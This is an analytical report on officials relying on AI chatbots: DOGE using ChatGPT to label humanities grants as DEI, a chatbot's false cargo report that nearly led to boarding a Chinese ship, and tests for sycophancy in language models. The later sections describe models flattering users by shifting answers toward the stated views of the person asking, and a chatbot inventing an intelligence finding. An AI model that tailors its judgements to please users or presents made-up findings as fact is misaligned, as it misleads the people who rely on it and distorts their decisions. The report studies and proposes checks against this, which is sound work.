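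The words "at all" meant that even the faintest connection was enough for a yes. Because the answer had to be yes or no, ChatGPT could indicate that a connection was faint only in its short explanation. Nobody had defined DEI, so ChatGPT could count almost anything as part of it, from recruiting minority students to preserving orchestral recordings. Fox could therefore learn very little about a grant from a yes, and he could take it to mean whatever he already had in mind.

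Fox testified that a grant about any particular "minority group" was DEI. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, as DEI because the event affected Black civil rights. Fox said he agreed with the label because the film focused on "a singular race". McDonald, who was no defender of DEI programmes, did not think the film was DEI.

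Fox's aim also determined which grants he asked about. He sent ChatGPT only those the staff had cleared, so its answers could only add grants to the list. If he had wanted to check the staff's work, he would also have asked about the grants they had rated high.

A yes from ChatGPT was weak evidence that a grant promoted DEI, even if we give ChatGPT the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the staff had wrongly cleared 5% of the 1,162 grants, or 58, and ChatGPT caught all of them. It flagged about 760 grants in total, so only about 8% of the flagged grants would have promoted DEI. A yes should therefore have raised an official's estimate that a grant promoted DEI from 5% to about 8%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

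McMahon guessed that ChatGPT might have been sycophantic, inferring from the repeated requests that its user wanted reasons to call grants DEI and supplying them to please him. But ChatGPT answered no for about a third of the grants, so it did not simply agree every time, and the wording of the question can explain much of the result without sycophancy. So many humanities projects have some connection to culture or identity that a much less agreeable model might still have answered yes to most of these questions.

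### The acting chairman's objection

On 1 April McDonald emailed Fox that the NEH considered the projects its staff had rated N/A "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He argued that DOGE had no justification for cancelling a grant if the reason given in the spreadsheet showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

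McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. They appeared in a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", and nothing he had been told suggested that they came from a machine, so he could not have given them more weight on that account. When he learned about it later, he said AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel, so naming ChatGPT in the spreadsheet would probably have made the labels less convincing to him.

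His objection failed because DOGE had taken control of the decision. The day before he sent it, Fox had told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to stay on its side. Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. Other NEH officials had even less chance to object. The agency's chief information officer, whose staff had helped compile the original ratings, told one grantee that they "didn't realize it was happening".

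### "ChatGPT's doing"

In court, the government argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, not the government. It also argued that it did not have to pay for speech it disagrees with, that cutting waste was a legitimate aim, and that the dispute belonged in the court that handles claims over federal contracts.

McMahon rejected all of this on 7 May 2026. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and pointed out that DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the defence to a lawyer submitting invented cases from a chatbot and then blaming the chatbot. She ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. Her order required the government to withdraw the cancellation notices, but not to pay the money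 immediately.

DOGE had cancelled grants because it associated them with a view it disliked. The court ruled that this violated the right to free speech, whether or not ChatGPT's labels were accurate.

Higher courts can review such a judgment, and McMahon said the law is unsettled on which court should hear some grant disputes. The facts about the prompt are more certain because the government admitted them, though it did not volunteer them. It first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to complete the record.

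### Did the answers persuade anyone?

McMahon found no example of Fox reading one of ChatGPT's reasons, disagreeing with it and sparing the grant. This may be automation bias, but an official who didn't care whether ChatGPT's labels were right would also have accepted them all.

DOGE's response when ChatGPT answered no is a better clue to whether Fox and Cavanaugh relied on its judgement. If they had, a no should have protected a grant. Instead, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, they presumed that the 400 or so unflagged grants were wasteful and cancelled those not "aligned" with the new administration. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. These presumably all came from the unflagged group, because Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be kept.

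The table shows what this implies. The numbers are approximate.

| Staff rating | ChatGPT's answer | Grants | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | Not asked | 300 | 100% |
| N/A | Yes | 760 | 100% |
| N/A | No | 400 | 90% |

A yes from ChatGPT removed a grant's small chance of being spared. If the 760 flagged grants had survived at the same rate as the unflagged ones, DOGE would have spared about 76 more grants, or roughly 5% of those it cancelled. Even this estimate may be too high, because the grants that survived were largely for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson, which ChatGPT was probably less likely to flag. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, the risk model helped determine which applications officials checked.

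ChatGPT may have persuaded Fox about particular grants. He probably had no opinion on the Boston Pops recordings until he saw a yes beside them, and at his deposition he defended several of the labels. But he was being sued by then, so his testimony is weak evidence of what he had thought ten months earlier. Nothing in the emails or testimony suggests that ChatGPT made him or Cavanaugh more certain that DOGE should cancel the NEH's grants. They mostly used its answers to justify a decision they had already made.

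Fox's keyword search had served much the same purpose without AI. It could find the word "tribal" in a description, but it couldn't explain what was wrong with a grant that contained none of his keywords. An aide could have written 760 such explanations, but would have taken much longer and might have questioned some of them. ChatGPT quickly produced a separate reason for each grant, which made the spreadsheet look like the result of 760 individual reviews.

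### Why the difference matters

When a machine persuades someone, their confidence rises, and we can ask whether the evidence justified the increase. But people can also use a machine to justify a decision without becoming more confident in it. Fox could have been 95% sure that a grant should be cancelled before he asked ChatGPT, and just as sure afterwards. A study that measured only his confidence would have found no effect, even though a scholar had lost a year's funding.

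A more accurate model can help an official who is willing to change their mind, but it would have done little for these grants. If ChatGPT had agreed with the NEH's staff about all 1,162, they would all have joined the group from which DOGE cancelled nine in ten. DOGE already had a correct assessment, because McDonald had told Fox that the projects were harmless. Limits on who could cancel a grant and a duty to disclose where the reasons came from would have helped more. The law already set such limits, but a court took more than a year to enforce them fully.

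A reason given only to justify a decision can still persuade later readers. In May 2025 DOGE announced on social media that it had cancelled a list of NEH grants and saved $163 million, and that future awards would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". Readers of that post could reasonably have assumed that someone had reviewed each grant and found that it promoted DEI. The ChatGPT prompt did not become public until the following year.

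## AI analysis in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States joined Israel in attacking Iran at the end of February 2026, and a two-week ceasefire followed in early April. The prompts American officials used during the war remain secret, so there is much less evidence here than in the case of the humanities grants, where a court made the government reveal what DOGE had asked ChatGPT.

In one account from the war, based on four anonymous sources, a chatbot wrongly concluded that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and American forces nearly boarded it. There is also a claim that agreeable AI helped draw Washington into the war, but it is mostly inference.

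### A false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the ship incident for CNN on 18 September. It began at Special Operations Command Pacific, which oversees American special forces in Asia and the Pacific. An analyst there had some intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, and asked a chatbot about it.

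According to CNN's account, quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot then combined public information with secret intelligence from intercepted communications and other signals, and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

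Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Two of CNN's sources said armed troops were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, for reasons that aren't clear, officials looked into the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called the operation off.

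One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is an unverifiable judgement about what China might have done. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not say where the ship was headed.

Many news outlets carried the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their coverage doesn't corroborate its four sources. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general full access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter cites a "public report" of a "potential AI-hallucination" (something false that an AI model has made up). The letter therefore isn't separate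 confirmation either.

### Over-reliance or an existing belief?

The report would have confirmed its recipients' beliefs if they already thought the ship was carrying nuclear components, but none of the accounts suggests that they did. The analyst seems to have asked a fairly open question about a manifest, although the exact wording is unknown. On this evidence, the episode looks like simple over-reliance on the chatbot. The analyst could presumably have checked its conclusion against the underlying intelligence, much as the students in Skitka's flight simulator could have checked the gauges.

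A more general suspicion may still have made the new report seem somewhat plausible to an officer who remembered an earlier seizure. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, a newsletter by Brittiney V (2026), cites a Wall Street Journal report that American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in November 2025 and seized Chinese components that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile programme.

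An example with invented numbers shows how much an earlier suspicion could matter. Suppose the chatbot flags 90% of the ships that carry nuclear components and only 1% of those that don't. A flag is then very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 90. But if only one ship in 1,000 carries such components, a search of 10,000 ships will correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 100. The table shows how likely a flagged ship is to carry such components, for three starting points.

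| Chance before the flag | Chance after it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 20 | 83% |

At 8%, officers should investigate further before sending a boarding party, while at 83% they could reasonably start preparing one. So a commander who already suspected Chinese ships might have reasoned correctly, provided there were good grounds for the suspicion. But if the analyst had mentioned the same suspicion in the prompt and it had influenced the chatbot's answer, the commander would have counted the suspicion twice.

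The commanders probably believed the report for reasons other than its machine origin, since officials learned only at the last moment that AI had been used. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Its readers would normally assume that a trained analyst had weighed the evidence. McDonald, at the NEH, also didn't know that he was reading a chatbot's reasons.

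The West Point cadets gave less weight to advisers that were still in testing, so a note naming the chatbot and describing how well it had been tested might have prompted an earlier check.

Analysts made mistakes before they had chatbots, and nobody has compared the error rates of reports written with and without AI. The chatbot clearly provided a quick way to connect the manifest to secret intelligence and present the result professionally. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," said one of CNN's sources, whom the newsletter quotes.

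According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. Schuler adds that the armed forces and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised to "unleash experimentation" with AI and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable and reliable, but they evidently did not ensure that readers of the report knew a chatbot had identified the cargo.

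The officials who examined the report stopped the operation when aircraft were already in the air. Sam Adams never came close to a similar success against MACV's figures. The officials had an advantage because the report was about a single ship and they could check it against the underlying intelligence, while Adams was challenging a total that his superiors had agreed to keep low.

### Did agreeable AI help start the war?

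Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and American forces used AI against Iran. The claim that AI helped draw Washington into the war combines these two facts, but they don't show that a chatbot agreed with President Trump, or with anyone advising him, about whether to attack.

In March, Defense One (2026) described research on over-reliance on AI to its military readers. It cited a Wharton business school study in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". It also cited Batista and Griffiths's number-guessing experiment. These studies give reason to worry that military analysts might rely too much on AI, but they are not evidence of what happened in the White House in February.

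Others have argued that the danger is serious. Before the war, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik argued in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) that sycophantic military AI would reinforce users' existing biases and lead armed forces to trust it too much. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo has also warned of the danger in TIME, and PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, has done the same. These are arguments about what AI could do to military judgement and should not count as findings about this war. PLA Daily also belongs to a rival military, which has an interest in how people see American AI.

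The table breaks the claim into steps and grades the public evidence for each.

| Step | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Chatbots tend to agree with their users | Strong, from experiments and tests of many models |
| American forces used AI in the war | Good, from several news organisations |
| Someone advising Trump asked an AI whether to attack | None known |
| The AI favoured an attack | None known |
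| Its answer made Trump more confident | None known |

Even if each of the last three steps is given a generous 50% chance of being true when the steps before it are true, the whole claim has only a 12.5% chance.

The lack of evidence doesn't refute the claim, though, because an aide who consulted a chatbot before a meeting would probably leave no public trace. Fox's prompts were uncovered only through a lawsuit.

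### What the military used AI for

Most known uses of AI in the war concern how to fight it. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that the air attack on Iran used tools from the AI company Anthropic, hours after Trump had declared that the federal government would stop using them. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) traces the quarrel to Anthropic's refusal to remove limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The timing shows that the armed forces depended on the tools enough to keep using them for the attack, but not that the tools had any part in Trump's decision to attack.

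Livingstone, a reporter for Defense News and Military Times, describes software that generated coordinates for hundreds of strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. At that pace, a reviewer has less chance to question a recommendation, although the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can review targets at once and planners can prepare some well in advance.

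One of those early strikes hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that about 120 children were killed, and other reports give higher total death tolls. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing who blamed human error, although many critics blamed AI.

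The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. This is compatible with what Albergotti's sources said, because the software may have used a record that people had failed to update. According to The Decoder, investigators found two main failures: someone missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and some of the military's systems did not share information. The note never reached the people who needed it, which could have happened even if nobody had deferred to a machine.

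Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said people had approved the strike on an Iranian school, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Human approval may be a weak safeguard if the people who give it defer to the software. Lawfare makes this argument, saying that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed a computer's wrong label. Kahn and colleagues, however, wrote that the crew had rejected a correct label. Because these accounts disagree about what the computer showed, the case is a poor guide to whether people trust machines too much or too little.

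Targeting can affect strategy. Software that finds hundreds of targets quickly could make a short, successful war look more likely, and a leader might then be more willing to start one. AI would then influence the decision through what the technology could do, even if no chatbot agreed with the leader.

### The warnings Trump received

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* gives a simpler account of how the war began, one that never mentions AI. It argues that the intelligence agencies warned Trump about the risks and that the failure lay in his decision.

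By this account, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came to Washington in early February with an optimistic case for war. He argued that Israel and the United States could quickly shatter Iran's military power, and that the pressure might even bring down its government. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, reportedly called regime change "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed it with an expletive. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the military risks but made no recommendation. Vice President JD Vance reportedly expressed scepticism about escalation.

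A Just Security article uses the term "permission capture" for cases where good intelligence reaches a president but loses influence because the president prefers people who make action sound easy. The article distinguishes this from ordinary confirmation bias because Trump heard the opposing case before he rejected it. It argues that once Trump's preference was clear, the people around him only had to agree enough to make caution look like weakness.

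The same thing happened during the war, according to the article. Pentagon briefings emphasised daily measures of success, much as MACV had in Vietnam, while leaked assessments described an Iran that could still attack with missiles and drones and threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

The article considers a more forgiving interpretation, that Trump faced conflicting assessments and made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. The article's answer is that most of his senior security officials had flatly rejected regime change by force. That is a fair answer on regime change, but an adviser could think regime change absurd and still support a limited attack on Iran's missiles. The evidence also comes largely from news reports of private discussions, and officials have reason to present themselves afterwards as sceptics of a war that went badly.

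Neither objection shows that AI played a role. If Trump wanted encouragement, Netanyahu had already given it to him, so a chatbot's agreement would probably have made little difference. Officials also seem to have kept voicing dissent. Ratcliffe and Rubio spoke bluntly and still lost the argument.

Just Security proposes that Congress receive a record of what the agencies thought before any use of force, including their confidence, assumptions and any dissent. Such a record could also help settle the question about AI if it showed which assessments had used it.

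### Asking Claude for the memo

In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a future in which a president relied so heavily on AI advice that society had handed over much of its decision-making. Alex de Waal, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School, decided to find out what such advice might have looked like before the war. He reports the result in World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*

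De Waal asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president, using only material that was public by 26 February 2026. The memo was to cover the possible outcomes of joining Israel in an attack that began with the assassination of Iran's supreme leader, and the risks of Iranian retaliation. Claude produced it in about four minutes and gave a probability for each of four outcomes.

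| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rapid collapse of Iran's political system | 10–15% |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% |
| Stalemate, with hardliners strengthened | 35–45% |
| A deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards | Close to zero |

The memo predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, activate its allied armed groups and strike American and Gulf facilities without waiting for the military situation to become clear. It warned that Israel would accept the collapse of the Iranian state, while the United States needed a stable successor government. It also urged the administration to weigh alternatives, such as sanctions and covert sabotage, before deciding.

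This memo suggests that a chatbot asked about war in February would not necessarily have encouraged a president who wanted to attack. But De Waal published only one run. The same model can give different probabilities when someone repeats a question, so we can't tell from a single memo whether 10 to 15% was typical.

De Waal also ran the test after the war had begun. He checked that every source in the memo dated from 26 February or earlier, but a model trained on information about the war, or one that found later news while searching, could still have chosen older sources that fitted what happened next. His prompt also described the attack as it actually took place, including the killing of the supreme leader, whereas an adviser in February would have had to consider several plans.

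Iran's government survived to negotiate a memorandum of understanding with Washington. Claude's memo gave it an 85 to 90% chance of surviving the first onslaught, while someone who put the chance of rapid collapse at 60% would have given it 40%. Had the memo been written beforehand, the government's survival would have favoured its figure by a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. That is modest evidence, about as much as one yes from an assessor of ordinary skill. The memo deserves less credit than that because it was written afterwards.

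The biggest limitation is the wording of De Waal's request. He asked for risks, so a sycophantic model would also have written a memo full of risks. He didn't say whether he favored the war, so Claude had no view to echo. If an aide had written that the president expected a quick victory and asked for a memo on how to achieve it, Claude might have written something much more encouraging. To test for sycophancy, De Waal would have had to make both requests many times and compare the probabilities of collapse that Claude gave.

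It is also doubtful that the memo would have changed Trump's mind. Tormala and Lu found that people are more open to an opposing argument when they think an AI wrote it, so the memo might have had some advantage over one from a human adviser. But the director of the CIA had reportedly already told Trump the memo's main conclusion, that Iran's government was unlikely to collapse quickly.

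## Ways to test whether a machine's agreement means anything

A leader's staff can run the comparison that De Waal did not. They can ask a model the same question many times, including the leader's opinion in some prompts, the opposite opinion in others, and no opinion in the rest, and then measure how much the answers change.

### Hiding the leader's view or reversing it

In an example with invented numbers, a minister wants to know whether a neighbouring country will back down if it faces sanctions. Staff write three versions of the request, all with the same facts, and give each version to a model in 100 new conversations. The model's answer is yes in 60% of runs when staff leave out the minister's view, 92% when they mention that the minister favours yes, and 28% when they mention that the minister favours no.

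A model unaffected by the minister's view would answer yes about 60% of the time in all three versions. When the minister favours yes, this model gives 32 more yeses per hundred answers. A minister who sees a single yes can't tell whether the model would have given the same answer without knowing the minister's preference.

To judge how much weight to give a yes, we also need to know how often the model answers yes when a country will not back down. Suppose the rates above are typical of countries that do back down. For countries that don't, suppose the model answers yes 30% of the time without the minister's view, and that the view changes its answers in the same proportions. In the rates above, the view of a minister who favours yes changed 32 of the 40 noes to yeses, or 80%. The same share of the 70 noes in every 100 answers here is 56, so the rate of yeses rises from 30% to 86%.

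| Minister's stated view | Yes if the country backs down | Yes if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Justified confidence, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 2 | 82% |
| Favours yes | 92% | 86% | 1.07 | 71% |
| Favours no | 28% | 14% | 2 | 82% |

A yes should therefore raise the minister's confidence by only about one point if the model knew the minister favoured yes. If the minister favoured no, a yes still counts as full evidence, like the rare objections from the executive's tool.

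The 60% is how often this model predicts that the country will back down, not the chance that this will happen. Another thousand runs would measure that rate more precisely but add no evidence about the country. Staff still need enough runs to see a difference between versions. With ten runs per version, a gap between six yeses and nine could easily be luck, but 50 per version would usually be enough to detect a gap between 60% and 90%.

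Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning. Every request contained both people's full accounts, and the researchers changed only the order of the accounts and which one they labelled as the user's. On average, the label shifted GPT-4.1's preference enough to move a model from a 1% to a 99% chance of siding with someone. For GPT-4.1, the label counted against the user in a minority of disputes, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, leaned towards the user in all 60.

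Telling a model to disregard the user's side was a poor substitute for hiding it. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 became biased against the user. Similarly, in decisions about loans and promotions, asking GPT-4.1 to imagine that it didn't know a person's race and gender moved its answers further from the ones it gave when it really didn't know. Adding a version of the case without these details didn't bring the answers closer either, because the original was still in the conversation. An aide who has already mentioned the minister's view should therefore start a new conversation.

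Staff should also show the leader the blind answer itself. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 verdicts from a copy that knew the two people in a quarrel only by letters. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Both models are old, and they gave one-word verdicts on private quarrels, so the effects could be larger or smaller in a briefing on sanctions.

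A model can pass this test and still be wrong. For example, a model that predicts rising share prices will keep rising will be too optimistic whatever the leader thinks. The leader's view can also affect the answer through the choice of facts or the question itself. Fox's prompt contained no opinion about any grant, but the words "at all" still made a yes more likely. TechTarget suggests building the opposing case in a new session, with a different person writing the prompt or a different model answering it.

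### Asking a neutral question

Rewording a prompt takes much less work than 300 runs. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much rewording helps. The researchers used GPT-5 to write 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, on hobbies, relationships and health. They turned each question into ten matching statements, some beginning "I believe" or "I am convinced". Three models answered every version ten times, and two AI graders scored the answers from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

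Answers to questions scored close to zero, and answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. If that difference is a share of the 15-point scale, it equals 3.6 points. That is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1, since most of the answers were replies to statements, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

Adding "I believe" to a plain statement made answers noticeably more sycophantic, and changing it to "I am convinced" made them only slightly more so. Changing "I" to "the user" reduced sycophancy a little, so an aide who writes "the minister believes" will probably get answers that are almost as sycophantic.

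The researchers also tested ways of handling a statement before the model answered it. The scores below come from their statistical model. A lower score means less sycophancy, and a score of zero means the sycophancy was average, not that there was none.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Score |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.13 |
| Model told not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Model rewrites it as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
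| Separate model rewrites it and passes on only the question | −0.55 |

The most effective treatment hides the user's view from the answering model. This fits Christian and Mazor's finding that hiding information from a model works better than asking the model to ignore it.

The low score for questions is partly due to the scoring method, though. A user who only asks a question gives the model no opinion to agree with, so its answer can hardly be scored as excessive agreement, even if it reaches the same conclusion as before. The study measured sycophancy, not accuracy, and Dubois and colleagues warn that results may differ in longer conversations and on other subjects.

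A question can also be loaded, as Fox's was. TechTarget contrasts asking a chatbot to "explain why divestment is correct" with asking it to assess whether to keep, restructure, partner or sell, and to state what evidence would settle the choice. An office could try several wordings of the same question on its own chatbot and compare the answers. *SyPS* (2026), a benchmark that compares wordings, includes one version in which the user is completely sure and another in which the user asks for reassurance.

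### Showing the prompt, the sources and the model version

A minister who receives only a conclusion can't check it in any of these ways. Someone else can repeat the request without the minister's view if they have the full conversation and the exact name of the model. The exact model matters because models differ a good deal in how sycophantic they are. In the tests by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than GPT-5.

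Staff also have to disclose the answers they discarded. In the sanctions example, suppose an aide hides the minister's view from the model but asks up to three times and stops at the first yes. If the country will back down, the aide gets a yes 94% of the time, slightly more often than by telling the model that the minister favours yes. A minister who saw only the last conversation would mistake it for an honest blind test.

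American intelligence agencies already have rules on sources and uncertainty, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the first version in 2007. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts should:

- identify the sources and methods behind a judgement, and describe the quality of the sources
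- separate intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong
- assess plausible alternatives
- explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones
- use fixed terms for probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%

Analysts must also state the probability of an event and their confidence in that judgement in separate sentences. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, so an analyst can think an event very likely and still have low confidence in that judgement. If a model answers yes 60% of the time, that rate is neither the probability of the event nor a level of confidence, and an analyst who reported it as "likely" would be misusing the probability scale.

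Under these rules, the report on the Chinese ship should have separated what the intelligence contained from what the chatbot inferred. The 2015 text, as amended in 2022, doesn't mention AI, but a chatbot's inference surely counts as part of a report's method. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* dates a further revision to June 2023, and AI now has its own directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*. Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) called for an update to ICD 203 to make clear who owns an analysis. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* treats how to verify that a language model meets ICD 203's standards as a research topic.

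Agencies don't always apply such rules well. According to the National Intelligence University, ICD 203 did not define levels of confidence, so analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently. Disclosure may also have little effect, as with the buried caveats in the 1967 estimate on Vietnam. A prompt in an appendix might not influence readers much either, especially if the main text is persuasive. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. No experiment seems to have tested whether leaders judge a conclusion better when they can see the prompt.

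### Recording human judgements first

If advisers write down their own answers before they see the machine's, the leader can tell how many independently reached the same conclusion as the machine. Suppose six of eight advisers privately write no, and all eight say yes after they see the machine's answer. The six may have had good reasons to change their minds, but the leader should not count their new answers as six more independent assessments. Over time, the leader can also use the written answers to see who was right when the advisers and the machine disagreed.

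There is little direct evidence that making a prediction before seeing the AI's improves decisions. Everyone did this in the experiment in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), so the results can't show what difference the order made. The paper does cite work by Buçinca and others in which "cognitive forcing", meaning steps that make people think harder about an AI's advice, reduced over-reliance.

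The answers should be private. If Colonel Hawkins had filled in such a form under his own name, he would probably have given MACV's official figure instead of the one he believed. Even with privacy, advisers who have committed to an answer may stick to it when the machine is right and they are wrong. Staff also need to keep the answers out of the prompt, or the model may echo them.

### Assigning someone to disagree

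A devil's advocate argues against a position to test it, whether or not they believe the argument. Chiang's team cites earlier research in which this improved group decisions. But people in this role tend to be less persuasive than real dissenters, and they may worry that the group won't accept them. So the researchers gave the role to a language model, GPT-3.5.

Groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a separate AI called RiskComp. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of its training data. RiskComp was right in 66% of test cases overall, but in only 48% of those involving such defendants. The devil's advocate argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's majority. In some groups it only asked questions at the start, and in others it joined the discussion.

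Groups relied on the AI, RiskComp, significantly more appropriately when a devil's advocate challenged it and replied to people's arguments. Challenging the majority made no significant difference. If this holds for leaders, they should have someone challenge the machine's conclusion as well as the group's. But the improvement came mainly on ordinary cases, not on those where RiskComp did no better than chance.

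People who worked with this version performed best but gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. A leader who judged the exercise by how the meeting felt would probably drop it.

The AI facilitator tested by Córdova and colleagues offered a counterargument when a group agreed quickly without raising objections. This was only one of its tasks, so nobody knows how much the counterarguments contributed to the groups' better decisions. They don't seem to have made the groups quarrelsome, since members sent nearly 60% more messages of agreement than members of groups without AI. Members started with information that pointed to different candidates, whereas a leader's advisers may all start with the same mistaken belief. The researchers expect that would make the task harder.

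When Lee and colleagues had an AI post its own counterarguments, junior members felt less marginalised and were more satisfied with the group's decision. These benefits are worth having, but senior members still usually got their way, so a leader could wrongly take the better atmosphere as a sign that the plan had been tested more thoroughly.

TechTarget recommends a named human challenger with access to the evidence and enough status to disagree without penalty. Sam Adams had that access but not the status. If advisers have already recorded their own judgements, a leader may be able to find a challenger who really disagrees and doesn't have to play a part.

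### A leader who avoids every check

A leader who wants confirmation can avoid these tests by stating a view, asking once, withholding the prompt and appointing a weak devil's advocate. Staff may be afraid to object. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that American intelligence officers are learning from firings and the loss of security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs.

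ICD 203 provides for an ombuds, an official analysts can complain to in confidence about bias or political pressure. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds can give advice, arbitrate and open inquiries, but the directive does not mention any power to change an assessment.

A written record won't stop such a leader, but other people can use it to see what happened. If every briefing that uses AI must include the result of a hidden-view test, readers can tell from a blank space that nobody reported one. Christian and Mazor similarly note that when a model overrules its blinded copy's answer, there is "a clear paper trail".

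In the humanities grants case, Fox's prompt became useful evidence only because a court made the government hand it over. The people whom a record might embarrass should therefore not control it. Software could log prompts automatically, and courts, inspectors general or legislators would need the right to read the logs. Even then, a leader could have the important conversation on a private phone. In wartime the logs would probably be secret, and an inspector might not see them until long after an attack.
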